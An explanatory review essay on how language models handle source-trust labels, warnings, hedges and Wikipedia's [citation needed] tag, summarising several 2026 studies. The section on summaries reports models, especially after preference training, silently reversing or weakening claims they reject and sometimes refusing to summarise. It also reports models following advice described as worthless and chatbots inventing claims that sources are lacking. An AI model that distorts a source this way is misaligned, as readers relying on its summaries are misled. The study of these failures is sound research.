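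Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did requests for more evidence. The changes were moderate. In one finetuned model with 4 billion parameters, lowering the labels reduced average confidence by 7.3 percentage points and raised the rate of requests by 6.7 points.

The labels also changed verdicts. Among cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the exchange, 4% to 23% of verdicts changed for the Qwen3 models, which had 4 or 8 billion parameters. For Veri-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for fact-checking, 16% to 50% changed.

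Most changes in the main dataset were to or from "not enough information", which is a defensible response to learning that all the evidence comes from untrustworthy sources. But 13% to 40% were complete reversals. One claim was that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. When the label on a Facebook source changed from low to high, a model switched from "supports" to "refutes", which happened to be correct, but it was 95% confident in both verdicts.

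Telling the models the rule didn't help. It raised the rate of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, in one case from 8.9% to 20.0%. But the prompt also advised models not to commit to a verdict when they had only low-trust evidence, and nearly all the changes in the 20.0% case involved the verdict "not enough information".

Su and colleagues also finetuned models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of changed verdicts in the main dataset rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, although the labels were not part of the reward. In the training data, the correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim that had a low-trust source, so the label was a useful shortcut. Training on each claim twice, with the labels swapped the second time, reduced the problem in four of six settings for the smaller model but had no detectable effect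 on the larger one.

A fact-checking system adds these labels on purpose to describe sources. A model that finds [citation needed] on a web page usually gets no explanation of the tag, so it has to rely on what it already knows about the phrase.

### Advice that comes with a warning

Su and colleagues' models responded to labels in the right direction. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* measured the size of models' responses, since a response in the right direction can still be far too small. The researchers gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions, along with advice about which option to choose. In one experiment, the advice came from a "predictor" described in the prompt as correct with probability *r* and otherwise equally likely to name any of the three wrong options.

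The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all the other answers. If the model accepts the description of the predictor, the logarithm of the odds for the suggested answer should change by:

```
change = log(3r / (1 − r))
```

At *r* = 25%, the predictor is no better than guessing, so the change is zero. Below 25%, the suggestion is evidence against the answer, and at 0% it rules the answer out. The table shows how often two models with thinking turned on chose the suggested answer.

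| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 49% | 49% | |
| 0% | 79% | 73% | Never choose it |
| 25% | 85% | 72% | Ignore the advice |
| 95% | 94% | 75% | Choose it much more often |

Both models followed advice that the prompt described as worthless or always wrong. They could use negative information, since both chose an answer less often when a professor said it was *not* correct, but they had difficulty working out from a number that the advice counted against the answer. This suggests that models may also have difficulty with [citation needed], which leaves the reader to work out how much to doubt the claim. A plain statement that the claim is wrong might have more effect.

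In another experiment, which was closer to reading a web page, the researchers put the advice in an excerpt that the prompt described as coming from an external question-and-answer page. In half of the runs, the excerpt came after a warning that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. Nearly all of the suggested answers were wrong. The table gives the average change in log-odds compared with no advice.

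| Who gives the advice in the excerpt | Qwen, no warning | Qwen, with warning | Gemma, no warning | Gemma, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A professor | 3.67 | 1.71 | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| The writer's dog | 2.01 | 0.99 | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning cut the effect by about 40% to 55%, but the remaining effect was still large. A change of 1.71 multiplies the odds by about 5.5, which would raise a probability from 50% to 85%.

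The models had only about 2 billion parameters because the researchers needed hundreds of answers to each question. Larger models may give more weight to warnings. Advice that names an answer to the question also stands out more than a tagged sentence in a long article. Still, the results suggest that a model can take account of a warning and yet rely too much on the text the warning applies to.

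### Summaries of claims that a model rejects

A summary can fail in the opposite way, by expressing more doubt than the document does. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair have the same wording except for the main claim, which is true or acceptable in one and false or objectionable in the other. Both present it as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked models for summaries and used another model to judge whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary that added a separate disclaimer still counted as faithful. The main measure is:

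```
gap = % faithful (claims the model accepts) − % faithful (claims it rejects)
```

When given a simple request for a summary, every model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, partly because it often refused to summarise the harmful documents.

Developers released copies of three open models from different stages of training. After pretraining, they finetuned the models on example answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

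| Model | Gap after finetuning on examples | Gap after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The kind of error also changed after DPO. For documents on sensitive topics such as health, the larger Tulu model's summaries were faithful 90.9% of the time before DPO and 36.3% afterwards. The share that stated the opposite of the document, without indicating that the claim had been changed, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that merely weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims", rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

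To find the cause, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models with and without the safety data that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. Removing that data made summaries of sensitive documents 7.5 points more faithful after DPO, but reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Rewriting the preference pairs to favor the faithful summary reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Developers' choice of preferences therefore matters a great deal, though the experiments don't show whether DPO is worse than other methods of training on the same preferences.

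When asked for a direct summary of 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time. In this test, they mostly hedged the claims and almost never stated the opposite. The researchers suggest that informal posts make their claims less forcefully, so the models soften them instead of reversing them.

Whether a hedge in a summary is an error depends on the source. If an article about kendo gives a date of 1919 without qualification, a summary that says "reportedly in 1919" adds doubt. If the article has [dubious] after the date, "reportedly" reasonably passes on the warning. To tell whether the tag caused the hedge, a researcher would need to compare summaries of the same article with and without the tag. Models would probably report the date as written, because the gap almost disappeared on subjects where they had no firm view.

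Summaries can also lose doubt that the original text expressed. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to drop conversational hedges, while more formal hedges mostly stayed or became slightly more common. Bracketed tags are neither kind of hedge. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) introduces a test of whether uncertain diagnoses remain uncertain when a model summarises or simplifies medical notes. It measures separately whether the diagnosis is kept and whether its level of certainty is unchanged. Researchers could score tagged claims in the same way, so that a summary that omits the kendo date isn't counted as presenting it as certain.

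### What a hedge tells the reader

When a model answers from memory, a hedge usually expresses its own uncertainty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested how well phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" do this for 13 models on 11 datasets. They asked each question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original sentence:

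```
confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)
```

They then averaged the confidence of all the sentences where a model used a given phrase. If "perhaps" averages 0.7 on one set of questions, it should average about 0.7 on others. This test is lenient because a model may use "perhaps" differently from people as long as it is consistent.

The average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The ranking of phrases from least to most confident seemed fairly stable across datasets for 11 of the 13 models, but much of this came from treating the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without that category, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For some models, then, whether they hedge is more informative than which hedge they use. The prompt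 told the models to hedge when uncertain, so the results don't show how often they would do so unprompted.

Even a perfect hedge of this kind would not show whether a claim has a source. A model can be certain of an unsourced date, or unsure of a fact for which a Wikipedia article cites a good source. "It may have been 1919" expresses uncertainty about the date, while "The article gives 1919 but cites no source" describes the article and can be correct even if the date is certain.

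Chatbots can invent statements about missing sources. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide for editors, says that chatbots often write that details of a subject "are not extensively documented in readily available sources" and then speculate about them. The guide describes the claim that documentation is lacking as speculation too. Such a sentence looks like a report on a claim's status, but the model may have written it only because it had nothing else to write about the subject.

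### Models and the tag itself

There is little evidence that models write [citation needed] without being asked. The same guide quotes the summary of an apparently AI-generated edit to an article about a radio band. The summary says the editor "indicated citation needs", but not what the editor had asked the chatbot to do. The guide also reports that chatbots often write faulty wikitext and invent templates, because developers don't usually train them on articles in wikitext form. A chatbot could therefore have learned the phrase and still get the template wrong.

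Several studies have asked models which sentences need a citation. In the tests by Quaremba and colleagues, the prompt listed reasons why a sentence might not need one, such as common knowledge or a description of a plot. A model could therefore do well by applying the list, even if it had learned nothing from the tags.

*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026) comes closest to testing an effect of [citation needed], and its task description gave no such list of reasons. Ando and Harada took 2,596 pairs of sentences from the *WikiSQE* dataset and asked 402 people and 11 models which sentence in a pair should have a citation. They then measured how often the people and the models chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked [citation needed].

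| Who chose | Share of [citation needed] sentences chosen |
| --- | --- |
| People | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% |
| Command R+ | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.9% |

Ten of the 11 models chose these sentences more often than people did. The largest difference, for Llama 3.3 70B, was 16 percentage points, or 27% in relative terms. Ando and Harada attribute it to the training data, where they expect the tag to be common.

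That explanation is plausible but untested, and there are at least two others. The sentences came from eight categories, and the only citation tag used to define any of them was the one for medical claims. So many of the [citation needed] sentences were probably about health, a subject on which developers train models to be careful. The models could also have learned what editors want by training on Wikipedia's footnotes, its policy pages or academic writing, without ever encountering the tags.

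The results for numbers don't fit the explanation well either. Editors often question exact dates and figures, so a model that had learned their habits should choose such sentences as needing citations. All 11 models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, though the gap was very small for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why the tags can't take the credit

If a chatbot reads the kendo article and correctly answers that the date has no source, it may have learned to do this from tagged sentences in pretraining. It could also have learned the meaning of "citation needed" from Wikipedia's help pages or from people using the phrase in arguments. Because the words are plain English, even a model that had never encountered the tag could probably work out what it means.

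Later training also changes this behaviour. Developers finetune chatbots on answers that express uncertainty, cite sources or correct false claims, and reward the answers people prefer. A small amount of data can change which sentences a model picks as needing a citation. Ando and Harada applied DPO to five models using about 1,200 pairs of sentences with people's choices. Agreement with people rose by about 9% to 12% in relative terms for three models and fell slightly for two. Without this training, Mistral Large and Command R+ had chosen [citation needed] sentences only slightly more often than people did, and Ando and Harada suggest that the two models' developers may have corrected for the bias.

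Poor behaviour is just as hard to trace to pretraining. Zahraei and colleagues' models became much less faithful during later training, so a model might have learned to pass on doubt in pretraining and then stopped doing so. A model that ignores tags may also have seen few of them in pretraining, since Hou and colleagues note that developers typically remove maintenance tags when they prepare Wikipedia text.

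Comparing different chatbots can't show how the tags affect what a model learns, because chatbots differ in pretraining text, size and later training all at once. Isolating the effect would require two models trained in the same way on the same text, except with the tags removed from one copy. None of these studies compared such a pair.
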